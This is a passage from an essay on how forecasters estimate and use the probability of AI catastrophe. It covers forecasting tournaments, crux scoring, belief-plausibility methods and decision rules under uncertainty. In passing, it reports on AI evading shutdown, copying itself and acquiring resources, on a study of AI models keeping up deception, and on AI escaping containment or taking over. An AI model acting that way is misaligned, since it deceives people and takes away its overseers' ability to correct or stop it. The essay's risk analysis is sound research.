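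A likelihood ratio also depends on what a person thinks doom would consist of. Carla and David both put the total probability of doom at 20%, but 18 of Carla's percentage points come from AI systems escaping control, and 18 of David's come from people seizing power. Suppose a new technique succeeds in tests, and both agree that this success was 11 times less likely if AI systems are going to escape than if they aren't. Carla's total falls to about 4%, and her odds of doom fall by a factor of 5.5. David's total falls only to 18.5%, and his odds fall by a factor of 1.1. Their odds change by different factors even though they agree about the evidence, so Gloomer should say that the evidence concerns loss of control before he says how much it changed his estimate.

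### Twenty-two people look for cruxes

In a 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute tested whether exchanging arguments brings people closer to agreement. The tournament included 80 superforecasters, who have outstanding records in forecasting contests, and 89 experts. Participants had incentives to share their best arguments for four months, but neither group materially changed the other's views (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025, *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*). The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%.

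Some readers suspected that participants hadn't engaged enough, or that the tournament lacked experts who could make the case for AI risk well. In April and May 2023, the institute therefore ran an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues recruited 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 people concerned about AI, mostly on the recommendation of staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the study (*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*). The median sceptic spent 80 hours on it and the median concerned participant 31.

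They forecast whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. Such a catastrophe meant either extinction or a collapse that kept the population below 1 million or world output below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years. A permanent dictatorship over a large and productive population would not count.

Participants argued on a private forum. Every two weeks, each also had a video call with someone from the other group, in which they tried to summarise each other's views. By the end, the median estimate had risen from 0.10% to 0.12% among the sceptics and fallen from 25% to 20% among the concerned participants. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, but three of them said this was because of how policymakers and the public had responded to AI.

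Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the remaining gap. Concerned participants could state the sceptics' main arguments, such as the difficulty of killing everyone and the number of things that would have to go wrong. The sceptics could explain why aligning AI is hard and why competition makes companies careless. But the sceptics gave little weight to theoretical arguments with many steps, which the concerned group treated as strong evidence. People who exchange likelihood ratios can also disagree about how strong the same evidence is.

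Scholars who work with their opponents also often fail to agree. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% of participants reported that someone's beliefs had shifted, 24% reported no shift, and about 41% gave more complicated answers.

### How the researchers scored the questions

The researchers and participants came up with about 250 possible cruxes, and the researchers turned the most promising into 33 precise questions. Participants worked on each question for about ten minutes, except for four that the researchers chose for about an hour's work each. Nearly all the questions were about events before 2030. Participants estimated how likely each event was and how likely a catastrophe would be if it happened. The researchers then calculated each participant's implied estimate of how likely a catastrophe would be if the event didn't happen.

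Rosenberg and colleagues call their score "value of information", but it measures the expected change in a person's belief, not the gain to any decision. They also express it as a share of the most that any question could achieve. The following formula reproduces their published examples. Let the uncertainty in a probability p be

H(p) = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p),

which is zero at 0% and 100% and highest at 50%. If the event has probability c, and the estimate of catastrophe would move from p to p₁ if it happened and to p₀ if it didn't, the share of uncertainty that the answer removes on average is

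1 − [c × H(p₁) + (1 − c) × H(p₀)] / H(p).

In one example, Alice puts the risk of catastrophe at 20%. She sees a 35% chance that AI will copy itself and avoid shutdown by 2030. Her estimate would rise to 28% if that happened and fall to 15.7% if it didn't. Learning the answer would remove about 2% of her uncertainty, similar to the reduction from the best questions for the concerned group.

By this measure, answering Ben's question about whether the risk is 30% or 90% would remove about 30% of his uncertainty, while answering Leo's question would remove less than 1% of his. Yet only the answer to Leo's question could change the foundation's choice. The score is useful for understanding why people disagree, but it is a poor guide to which question a funder should pay to answer.

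### The best cruxes

The table shows some of the highest-scoring questions about events before 2030. Each figure is a group median, so the figures in a row aren't always exactly consistent with each other.

| Event | Group | Chance it happens | Risk if it does | Risk if it doesn't | Uncertainty removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least three of five named alignment researchers halve their estimates of the risk | Concerned | 20% | 6% | 32% | 2.4% |
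| Two major powers declare war on each other and fight for at least a year | Concerned | 11.5% | 40% | 19% | 2.0% |
| Evaluators conclude that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and evade shutdown | Concerned | 25% | 25% | 23% | 1.4% |
| The same conclusion by evaluators | Sceptics | 1% | 1% | 0.1% | 0.9% |
| The median superforecaster gives extinction from AI at least a 5% chance | Sceptics | 5% | 1% | 0.02% | 1.2% |
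| Top superforecasters become over 90% sure that a technology able to cause extinction will exist by 2100 | Sceptics | 20% | 0.75% | 0.19% | 0.5% |

The best question for each group was whether people it already trusted would change their minds. The answer can predict a change of view but not explain it, so a decision-maker would still need to know what had persuaded those people. The two groups' lists of questions otherwise had little in common. The concerned group cared most about progress on alignment, while the sceptics cared most about lethal technology and real demonstrations of AI seeking power.

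The evaluators' question reduced disagreement between the groups the most. Rosenberg and colleagues expected its answer to narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5, or by about 5%. Each individual's own best question did somewhat better, removing about 5% of the median concerned participant's uncertainty and nearly 10% of the median sceptic's.

Several popular topics scored zero for the median person in both groups, including whether the US economy would grow by an average of 4% a year until 2030 and whether the US government would require tests of AI systems before deployment. The concerned group gave the testing requirement an 80% chance and the sceptics gave it 10%, but the median person in each group would not have changed their estimate of the risk because of the outcome.

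Mandatory testing could still be useful. Most participants seem to have considered everything that news of a testing law would tell them, and such a law, like the treaty that governments sign only after alarming failures, could reduce the risk even if its passage was a bad sign. An official deciding whether to require tests needs an estimate of the tests' effect, which these forecasts don't provide.

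The score also gives little weight to warning signs that are unlikely to occur. If AI killed large and growing numbers of people in two separate events by 2030, the median sceptic's estimate would rise from 0.1% to 1.3%. But sceptics thought such events so unlikely that the question scored close to zero. A government could still sensibly decide in advance how to respond to them.

### Conditional trees

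In a parallel study, the institute asked experts to suggest the questions. For *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters for about an hour each. The interviewees estimated the chance that AI would reduce the human population below 5,000 by 2100. They then described events along one path to that outcome, usually at three dates, and said how each event would change their estimate. To discourage far-fetched stories, the interviewers asked for events with at least a 10% chance of happening at that point on the path.

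The result is a small Bayesian network, a diagram of how some events change the probability of others. Interviewees could learn to make one in about ten minutes, and could win $1,000 if their interview produced one of the best questions.

The researchers wrote 75 questions from the interviews, and eight superforecasters judged them. Nine of the 13 interview questions chosen for a comparison scored higher than any of ten popular AI questions from two forecasting sites. Among questions about events before 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as the popular ones.

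The best question from the interviews asked whether AI would cause deaths on a large scale and the response would be ineffective. It removed 6.3% of the superforecasters' uncertainty on average. The second-best question removed 3.6% and covered several ways in which AI might take away people's basic rights by 2030, such as freezing the assets of at least 1% of a country's population for more than a year. The best question from the forecasting sites removed only 0.3%. So interviews can produce much better questions than the popular ones on forecasting sites, but even the best leaves most of the uncertainty.

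The evidence is thin because only eight people made the judgements, and they spent a minute or less on some of them. The method also takes a lot of work, though McCaslin and colleagues suggest that language models could do part of it. Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, have since used AI agents to write 1,499 varied forecasting questions and to determine the answers several months later. This greatly reduces the work of writing questions, but questions answerable within months may have little to do with the risk by 2100.

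Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024), a series on a public forecasting site, lets anyone try the best questions from the interviews. Visitors forecast four of the indicators and then estimate the chance of near-extinction with and without each one.

The institute's 2026 expert panel used a much broader condition, the overall pace of AI progress by 2030. The panel's median forecast of mass deaths from AI by 2100 was five times higher for rapid progress than for slow progress. In 2023, by contrast, the evaluators' question hardly changed the median concerned participant's forecast. However, the rapid scenario combines many developments, so it is less useful for identifying which of them matters. Forecasting Research Institute's *About FRI* also lists forecasts of what would happen under different policies, which are closer to what a government needs.

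### Maps of whole positions

A few cruxes show only part of what a person believes. Rob Bensinger, who ran the two-question survey in 2021, tried to show more in 2023 with a chart that recorded many parts of a person's view of AI at once. Raymond Arnold's post *Yudkowsky on "Don't use p(doom)"* describes the chart as more nuanced but too complex for regular use. It suggests using the chart only for occasional surveys that take some effort, because a quick measure of opinion can include only a couple of questions.

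The more ambitious MTAIR project (Modeling Transformative AI Risks) mapped the hypotheses behind arguments about AI risk and aimed to turn the map into a quantitative model. The model would let users change a hypothesis and see how the probabilities relevant to a decision changed. In *How should we think about the decision relevance of models estimating p(doom)?*, Mo Putera wondered whether people who wanted such estimates should wait for MTAIR. The quantitative model was still a long-term goal when he wrote, so the project had not supplied the thresholds he was looking for.

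Putera also doubted that detailed models reduce disagreement. Supporters say that a model clarifies the key points of disagreement, but he saw little sign of this in public discussions of existing models. He did find useful advice in a model by Froolow, who recommended that funders spend less on estimating the overall risk and more on narrower questions, such as whether humanity could stop an AI system that already had substantial resources from taking over. An answer would help a funder choose between preventing such systems and preparing to contain them.

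### Objections and replies

The experiments support the objection that near-term questions explain little of a long-term disagreement. The two groups' medians were about 25 percentage points apart. The gap would be 24 points if the evaluators found dangerous capabilities by 2030 and 23 points if they didn't. If ten separate questions each closed 5% of the remaining gap, about 60% of the original gap would remain.

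The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* replies that no single question is likely to close a large gap, because people who expected its answer to bring them together would already disagree less. It would also be mathematically inconsistent for a sceptic who puts the risk at 0.1% to expect more than a 10% chance of learning something that would raise their estimate above 1%. Several answers together might have a larger effect, but the researchers didn't ask participants how they would react to combinations.

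A question can also be useful when it doesn't reduce the disagreement. Suppose both groups agree on strict rules that apply only if evaluators find that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and evade shutdown. The median sceptic thinks this has a 1% chance of happening by 2030 and so expects to give up almost nothing by agreeing. If it does happen, the sceptic's risk estimate rises to 1%, which one sceptic in the study called high. The concerned group gets its rules in a case that it considers quite likely. The deal could fail if the evaluators notice the danger too late.

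The pace of change explains more of the disagreement than any near-term event. Both groups thought AI would probably outperform people at more than 95% of economically important mental work by 2100 (the median probability was 90% among the sceptics and 88% in the concerned group). But the concerned group expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the sceptics by 2450. When asked about the next thousand years and a wider range of disasters, including a halving of the population and widespread misery, the sceptics gave a 30% chance and the concerned group 40%.

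Another objection is that a shared list of questions assumes that people divide up the world in the same way. *All forecasting is conditional forecasting* raises this objection to the institute's study and suggests filling in another person's model with one's own probabilities. If David did this with Carla's model, he would soon notice that it hardly accounted for dictators. This works well for two people, but 22 participants would have to fill in 21 models each. With a common list, the researchers could at least see that the two groups were uncertain about different things.

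Some disagreements may also be about how to reason, which no forecast about AI would settle. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started from the many species that died out after humans arrived. A reader of the institute's summary suggested that concerned people rely on long theoretical arguments because they are predicting a break with history, which precedent can't support. Another replied that long arguments about the future are usually wrong, and that this one's failure to persuade a group of proven forecasters is strong evidence against it. That reply has some merit, but most evidence about forecasting skill comes from questions that resolve within two years, and nobody knows how well that skill applies to questions about 2100.

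Defenders of p(doom) can also point out that discussing an overall probability sometimes helps people find the point on which they disagree. One participant in the 2022 tournament found arguing about a precisely defined probability of doom frustrating, but learned from the argument that the main disagreement was about whether AI would transform the world this century. Shapira makes a similar case for asking guests for their number at the start of a debate. In both cases, though, the number is useful because someone then asks why it is so high or low.

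Sometimes the explanation shows that the gap matters less than it seemed. The concerned group gave a median probability of 32% that AI would kill more than 60% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100, and the sceptics gave 1%. One sceptic thought a gap of roughly this size should not affect policy, because both risks were far too high. That is reasonable for cheap precautions such as DNA screening, but not for a global ban on superintelligence.

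## Stating how much is unknown

A single probability doesn't show how much its author knows. Gary Marcus reports in *p(doom)* that the researcher Katja Grace put the overall probability of doom at 19% in a talk, then told her audience not to take the figure too seriously because she might change it the next day. An insurer who has counted thousands of floods could also put the probability of a flood at 19%, but wouldn't expect to change it the next day.

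Risk analysts therefore distinguish randomness from ignorance. When you roll an ordinary die, randomness is the only reason you can't predict the result. If you don't know what is on some of the faces, ignorance is a second reason. Lohn, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, thinks ignorance is by far the larger problem for AI risk. For example, one study found that AI models kept up deceptive behaviour 85% of the time, but nobody knows when future systems would start deceiving people or how society would respond.

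### Belief and plausibility

Lohn wants experts to report belief and plausibility as well as a probability. Belief is the strength of the evidence that something will happen. Plausibility is 100% minus the strength of the evidence that it won't.

Suppose you have seen only three faces of a six-sided die. One has a star and two are blank.

- Your belief that you will roll a star is 1/6, because you know of only one star.
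- The plausibility of a star is 4/6, because only two faces are certainly blank.
- Your best guess at the probability might be 1/3, because one of the three faces you have seen has a star.

The last answer assumes that the hidden faces resemble the visible ones. Someone who gave each hidden face an even chance of having a star would put the probability at 5/12, or about 42%. The belief and plausibility would still be 1/6 and 4/6.

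For AI risk, an expert would divide 100% among evidence for catastrophe (C), evidence against it (N) and ignorance (I). Belief is C and plausibility is C + I. Lohn calculates the probability as C/(C + N), which leaves out ignorance, so two experts can give the same probability even if they assign very different shares to ignorance.

| Expert | Evidence for | Evidence against | Ignorance | Belief | Plausibility | Probability |
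|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well informed | 25% | 75% | 0% | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| Almost entirely ignorant | 0.1% | 0.3% | 99.6% | 0.1% | 99.7% | 25% |

The second expert's 25% depends heavily on Lohn's formula. If the expert split the ignorance evenly between catastrophe and safety, the probability would be about 50%.

Lohn suggests that policymakers keep asking for probabilities but also ask how certain people are that a risk will occur and how certain they are that it will not. Policymakers could also ask how strong the evidence is on each side.

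The answers might show that people disagree less than their probabilities suggest. In the Forecasting Research Institute's study of sceptics and concerned people, the concerned group's estimate started about 250 times higher than the sceptics'. Lohn points out that both groups could still have had the same 0.05% belief in catastrophe if the sceptics had much more evidence against it. But he doubts that they did, because the concerned group also gave more weight to the arguments for catastrophe.

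Plausibility is easy to misread because someone who knows nothing about a danger, however far-fetched, has a belief of 0% and a plausibility of 100%. Lohn expects that high plausibility figures for AI may lead to more aggressive policies. Before acting on a high figure, an official should check whether it is high because experts have evidence of danger or because they have no evidence either way.

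### Combining experts' judgements

Suppose one expert is 15% certain of catastrophe and another is 20% certain. Before combining their views, an analyst has to decide whether the remaining 85% and 80% represent evidence against catastrophe or simply ignorance.

Suppose one expert assigns 15% to catastrophe and another assigns 20%. If the remaining 85% and 80% are evidence against catastrophe, the analyst multiplies the experts' figures together. Agreement on catastrophe gets a weight of 0.15 × 0.20 = 3%, and agreement on safety gets 0.85 × 0.80 = 68%. The other 29% is conflict, where one expert's evidence contradicts the other's. Dempster's rule discards the conflict and scales up the rest, so belief in catastrophe is 3/71, or 4.2%. Yager's rule counts the conflict as ignorance, so belief stays at 3% and plausibility rises to 32%.

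The analyst can also allow for unreliable experts. If each expert is 30% reliable, the analyst multiplies their figures by 0.3 and treats the remaining 70% as ignorance.

| What the analyst assumes | Belief and plausibility, Dempster's rule | Belief and plausibility, Yager's rule |
|---|---|---|
| The rest is ignorance | 32% and 100% | 32% and 100% |
| The rest is evidence against catastrophe | 4.2% and 4.2% | 3% and 32% |
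| The rest is evidence against, but the experts are 30% reliable | 7.8% and 58% | 7.6% and 59% |

The first assumption gives a belief about ten times higher than the second, even though the experts' certainty of catastrophe is the same. This is a good reason to ask them how certain they are that catastrophe won't happen.

Combining two experts' figures of 15% and 20% into a belief of only 4.2% makes sense if each has separate evidence that catastrophe is unlikely, because two independent reasons for optimism are stronger than one. If both have read the same articles, the analyst should look for a compromise instead. Lohn suggests logarithmic pooling, which multiplies the square roots of their figures and rescales the results to add up to 100%. If the remaining 85% and 80% are treated as evidence against catastrophe, pooling gives about 17%. Experts on AI risk have mostly read the same arguments,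 so pooling is usually the better choice for them.

Lohn admits that the rules can produce strange results and that no rule is always best. He also says that experts may be no better at judging the strength of evidence than at judging probabilities, and that they have had less practice at it. His main aim is to communicate risk more clearly, and asking the two questions can help with that even if nobody combines the answers.

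### Deciding with an interval

A simpler way to show ignorance is to give a range. *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation* (2026) gives the example of an evaluator who estimates a 25% to 50% chance that a model produces inaccurate information, rather than a 40% chance.

A range can be enough for a decision. The foundation choosing between inspections and a medical programme has a risk threshold of 20%, so its advisers don't need an exact figure if the whole range falls on one side of that threshold. But if the range is 5–25%, either project could be better, and the foundation needs another rule for choosing between them.

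One such rule, maximin, is to choose the option with the best worst case. Another, minimax regret, is to choose the option with the smallest maximum regret, where regret is how much worse an option turns out than the best alternative would have.

| Project | Value if the risk is 5% | Value if the risk is 25% | Worst case | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inspections | 96 | 80 | 80 | 3.75 |
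| Medical programme | 99.75 | 78.75 | 78.75 | 1.25 |

Under maximin, the foundation should choose inspections, because their worst case is 80 units, compared with 78.75 for the medical programme. Under minimax regret, it should choose the medical programme, because it could lose 3.75 units by wrongly choosing inspections but only 1.25 by wrongly choosing the medical programme.

Minimax regret seems more sensible here, because maximin ignores how much better the medical programme would be at a low risk. *Decision Making with Linear Constraints on Probabilities* (2013) gives a far more extreme example, in which one action is worth between 4.8 and 6 units and another between 4.7 and 950. Someone following maximin would choose the first, giving up a possible gain of more than 900 units to avoid a possible loss of 0.1.

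Both rules depend on where the range ends, which may be as hard to judge as the probability itself. If the advisers raised the top of the range from 25% to 40%, the foundation should choose inspections under minimax regret too.

A compromise called the Hurwicz criterion takes a weighted average of the best and worst cases. Under this criterion, the foundation should choose inspections only if it gives more than 75% of the weight to the worst case. But giving 75% of the weight to a risk of 25% and the rest to a risk of 5% has the same effect as estimating the risk at 20%. *Decision-Making with Belief Functions* (2018) covers a version of the criterion for belief and plausibility, and mentions a proposal to interpret the weight as the probability that whatever people don't know will turn out badly. Someone who uses a range to avoid choosing a probability may therefore still end up choosing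 one.

### A low-risk world or a high-risk world

A range gives only the highest and lowest plausible risks, while a distribution also gives the probability of each level in between. *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* argues that the distribution matters at least as much as the average. The health economist Alex Bates, who posts online as Froolow, wrote it for the Future Fund's contest.

Bates surveyed 42 people interested in AI risk, 14 of whom considered themselves at least marginally expert. He asked about six steps, adapted from a model by Joe Carlsmith, that would together lead to a catastrophe from out-of-control AGI. Respondents gave the probability of each step, assuming that someone had built AGI and that the earlier steps had happened.

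| Step | Average answer |
|---|---|
| People have strong incentives to build AGI and use it | 97.2% |
| Aligned AGI is much harder to build than misaligned AGI that still looks attractive | 72.8% |
| Nobody deliberately gives the AGI a catastrophic task | 62.5% |
| The AGI gets the means to do great damage | 85.1% |
| It permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 57.0% |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 87.2% |

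Multiplying the averages gives a risk of 18.7%. Bates then applied a method that Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord had used to study why people see no sign of aliens. For each of the six steps, he picked one respondent's answer at random, then multiplied the answers together. He repeated this 5,000 times.

About half of the results were below 3%, and about 5% of them were 50% or higher. Low results are common because one low answer can make the whole product small, and no high answer can make up for it. Six answers of 60% give a risk of about 5%. Changing one of them to 10% lowers the risk to 0.8%, but changing one to 100% raises it only to 8%.

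Bates's best-known figure, a 1.6% risk, is a geometric mean of the 5,000 results, which gives a lot of weight to very low ones. The right number for a bet is the ordinary average, which was 9.65% in the forum version of *Dissolving AI Risk*, where the figures differ somewhat. A commenter there gives the example of a gamble that is equally likely to have a 1% or a 49% chance of winning. The overall chance is 25%, so a bet that pays $80 for a win and loses $20 otherwise is a good one. Someone who used Bates's kind of average would put the chance at about 9% and refuse the bet. Bates answered that he had only a weak preference for his average and cared much more about the distribution.

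The distribution has a more serious problem, which Bates acknowledges. His method assumes that the steps are independent, but someone who is pessimistic about one step may be pessimistic about them all. Suppose half of the respondents give 90% to every step and the other half give 30%. Multiplying each person's own answers would give 53% for the first group and less than 0.1% for the second, an average of about 27%. Picking each step's answer at random from both groups would give an average of less than 5%, and most of the results would come from combinations of answers that nobody gave.

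Even so, Bates's advice to funders doesn't depend on his exact figures. He thinks they should prepare separate strategies for a low-risk world and a high-risk world instead of a single strategy for medium risk. If the risk is high, people might give up many of AGI's economic benefits to prevent a catastrophe. If it is low, they could treat AGI as they treat natural pandemics, mostly trusting countries to be careful and spending heavily if something goes wrong. The low-risk strategy works only if a disaster starts slowly enough for people to respond.

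He also recommends spending much more on finding out which world we are in. Suppose there is a 75% chance that the risk is 2% and a 25% chance that it is 74%, so the average is 20%. A moratorium would halve the risk but make a future without catastrophe 10% less valuable.

| World | Value without a moratorium | Value with a moratorium |
|---|---|---|
| Low risk (2%) | 98 | 89.1 |
| High risk (74%) | 26 | 56.7 |
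| Average | 80 | 81 |

A government that had to decide now should choose the moratorium, just as it should if the risk were certainly 20%. But if it could find out which world it was in before deciding, it would adopt the moratorium only in the high-risk world. The expected value would then be 87.7 units, so finding out is worth 6.7 units. If the government can't learn anything in time, its choice depends only on the average risk.

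Bates wants funders to study whether people could stop an AI from taking over. The answer would help to distinguish the two worlds. If people would succeed at least 60% of the time, we are probably in the low-risk world. His experts put the chance that containment would fail at 76%, a more pessimistic estimate than the full group's.

Another comment on the forum version warns that there are many ways to split an average into different worlds. A 10% risk might be an even chance of 1% or 19%, or a 10% chance of 99.1% and a 90% chance of 0.1%. A split is useful only if it describes facts that someone could discover, or that affect how well a project would work. Bates's split describes differences of opinion among the people he surveyed, so it is weak evidence about which worlds are likely.

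### Whether the estimates are too unreliable for policy

Some critics would go further and keep these estimates out of public policy. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic in only three ways.

One way to estimate the probability is to count similar events, but nothing similar to human extinction from AI has ever happened. Data on present harms don't help much either. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, titotal points out that the trend in deaths from AI so far would probably suggest a tiny risk of extinction, but that trend reflects today's technology, not the systems people worry about.

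The second is to use a reliable theory. Scientists have seen thousands of small asteroid impacts and can calculate how often larger ones should happen. Nobody has a comparable theory of how technology and governments will develop.

The third is to rely on a forecaster's judgement. Narayanan and Kapoor consider such estimates little more than guesses and note that some estimates in the 2022 tournament differed by a factor of at least 100. They don't think a good track record on other questions helps.

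They also argue that track records can't expose people who exaggerate tiny risks. Suppose two forecasters always know the true probability, but the second never gives an answer below 1%. With a common scoring method, it would take about a hundred million forecasts from each to show reliably that the first is better. This is a good reason to doubt a forecast of 1%, because the true probability might be one in a million. It is less relevant to a forecast of 20%, because someone who often gave 20% to one-in-a-million events would soon have a bad record.

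Their last reason is that a democratic government has to justify a restriction to the people whose freedom it limits, especially if some of them bear most of the burden. For example, a company that benefits from freely available AI models could reasonably ask why it should give them up because of a guess.

Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that governments should reject restrictions on AI development. They recommend policies that suit a range of risk estimates and do more good than harm even if the risk is negligible. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) similarly recommends investments that are useful in many scenarios, such as evaluation standards, monitoring and safety research, but it also calls for serious planning in case transformative AI arrives soon.

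A commenter on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay replied that if nobody can estimate the risk, governments should also ask whether their policies would be good enough for a high risk. Narayanan and Kapoor also say that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk, but that is hard to know if the risk is so difficult to estimate.

Another reply is that acting without a number still implies one. The moratorium described above is worth adopting if the risk is above about 18%. An official who accepts that it would halve the risk at that cost, but still rejects it, is acting as if the risk were lower than 18%. The official may also have other reasons, such as doubting that it would work or believing that governments have no right to impose it. Requiring a policy to do more good than harm even at a negligible risk rules out the moratorium, however dangerous AI turns out to be.

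Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong* answers that institutions often allocate money without such a number. Governments prepare for pandemics without agreeing on the probability of the next one. They can fund several approaches, start with cheap, reversible measures, and spend more once they see results. This is sensible when a mistake does little harm and can be corrected later. It is less helpful for deciding on a moratorium, which is expensive from the start, or for preventing a catastrophe that comes without warning.

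Others defend using numbers even for events that have never happened. Hickman (2024), in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*, argues that such numbers can be useful for policy. Astral Codex Ten's *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities* points out that whole percentages give people about 100 options instead of just "likely" and "unlikely". That makes it easier to state an opinion clearly, but it doesn't make the opinion more accurate.

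Marcus agrees that nobody can estimate the risk precisely, but says that "imprecision is not an excuse for inaction". People take precautions against a synthetic biology disaster even though nobody can estimate the chance of one either. His argument is a good answer to anyone who would ignore AI risk until someone measures it, but it doesn't show which precautions are worth taking. Marcus himself uses a rough judgement of the risk to decide that. For instance, he opposes bombing data centres because he doesn't think the danger is likely or imminent enough to justify it.

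Aryeh Englander, a doctoral student whom Marcus quotes, suggests that people first work out the levels of risk at which their choice would change, then estimate the plausible range of risk, and do more analysis only if that range includes one of those levels. Englander admits that the exact levels are difficult to decide. They depend partly on how much risk people are willing to tolerate.
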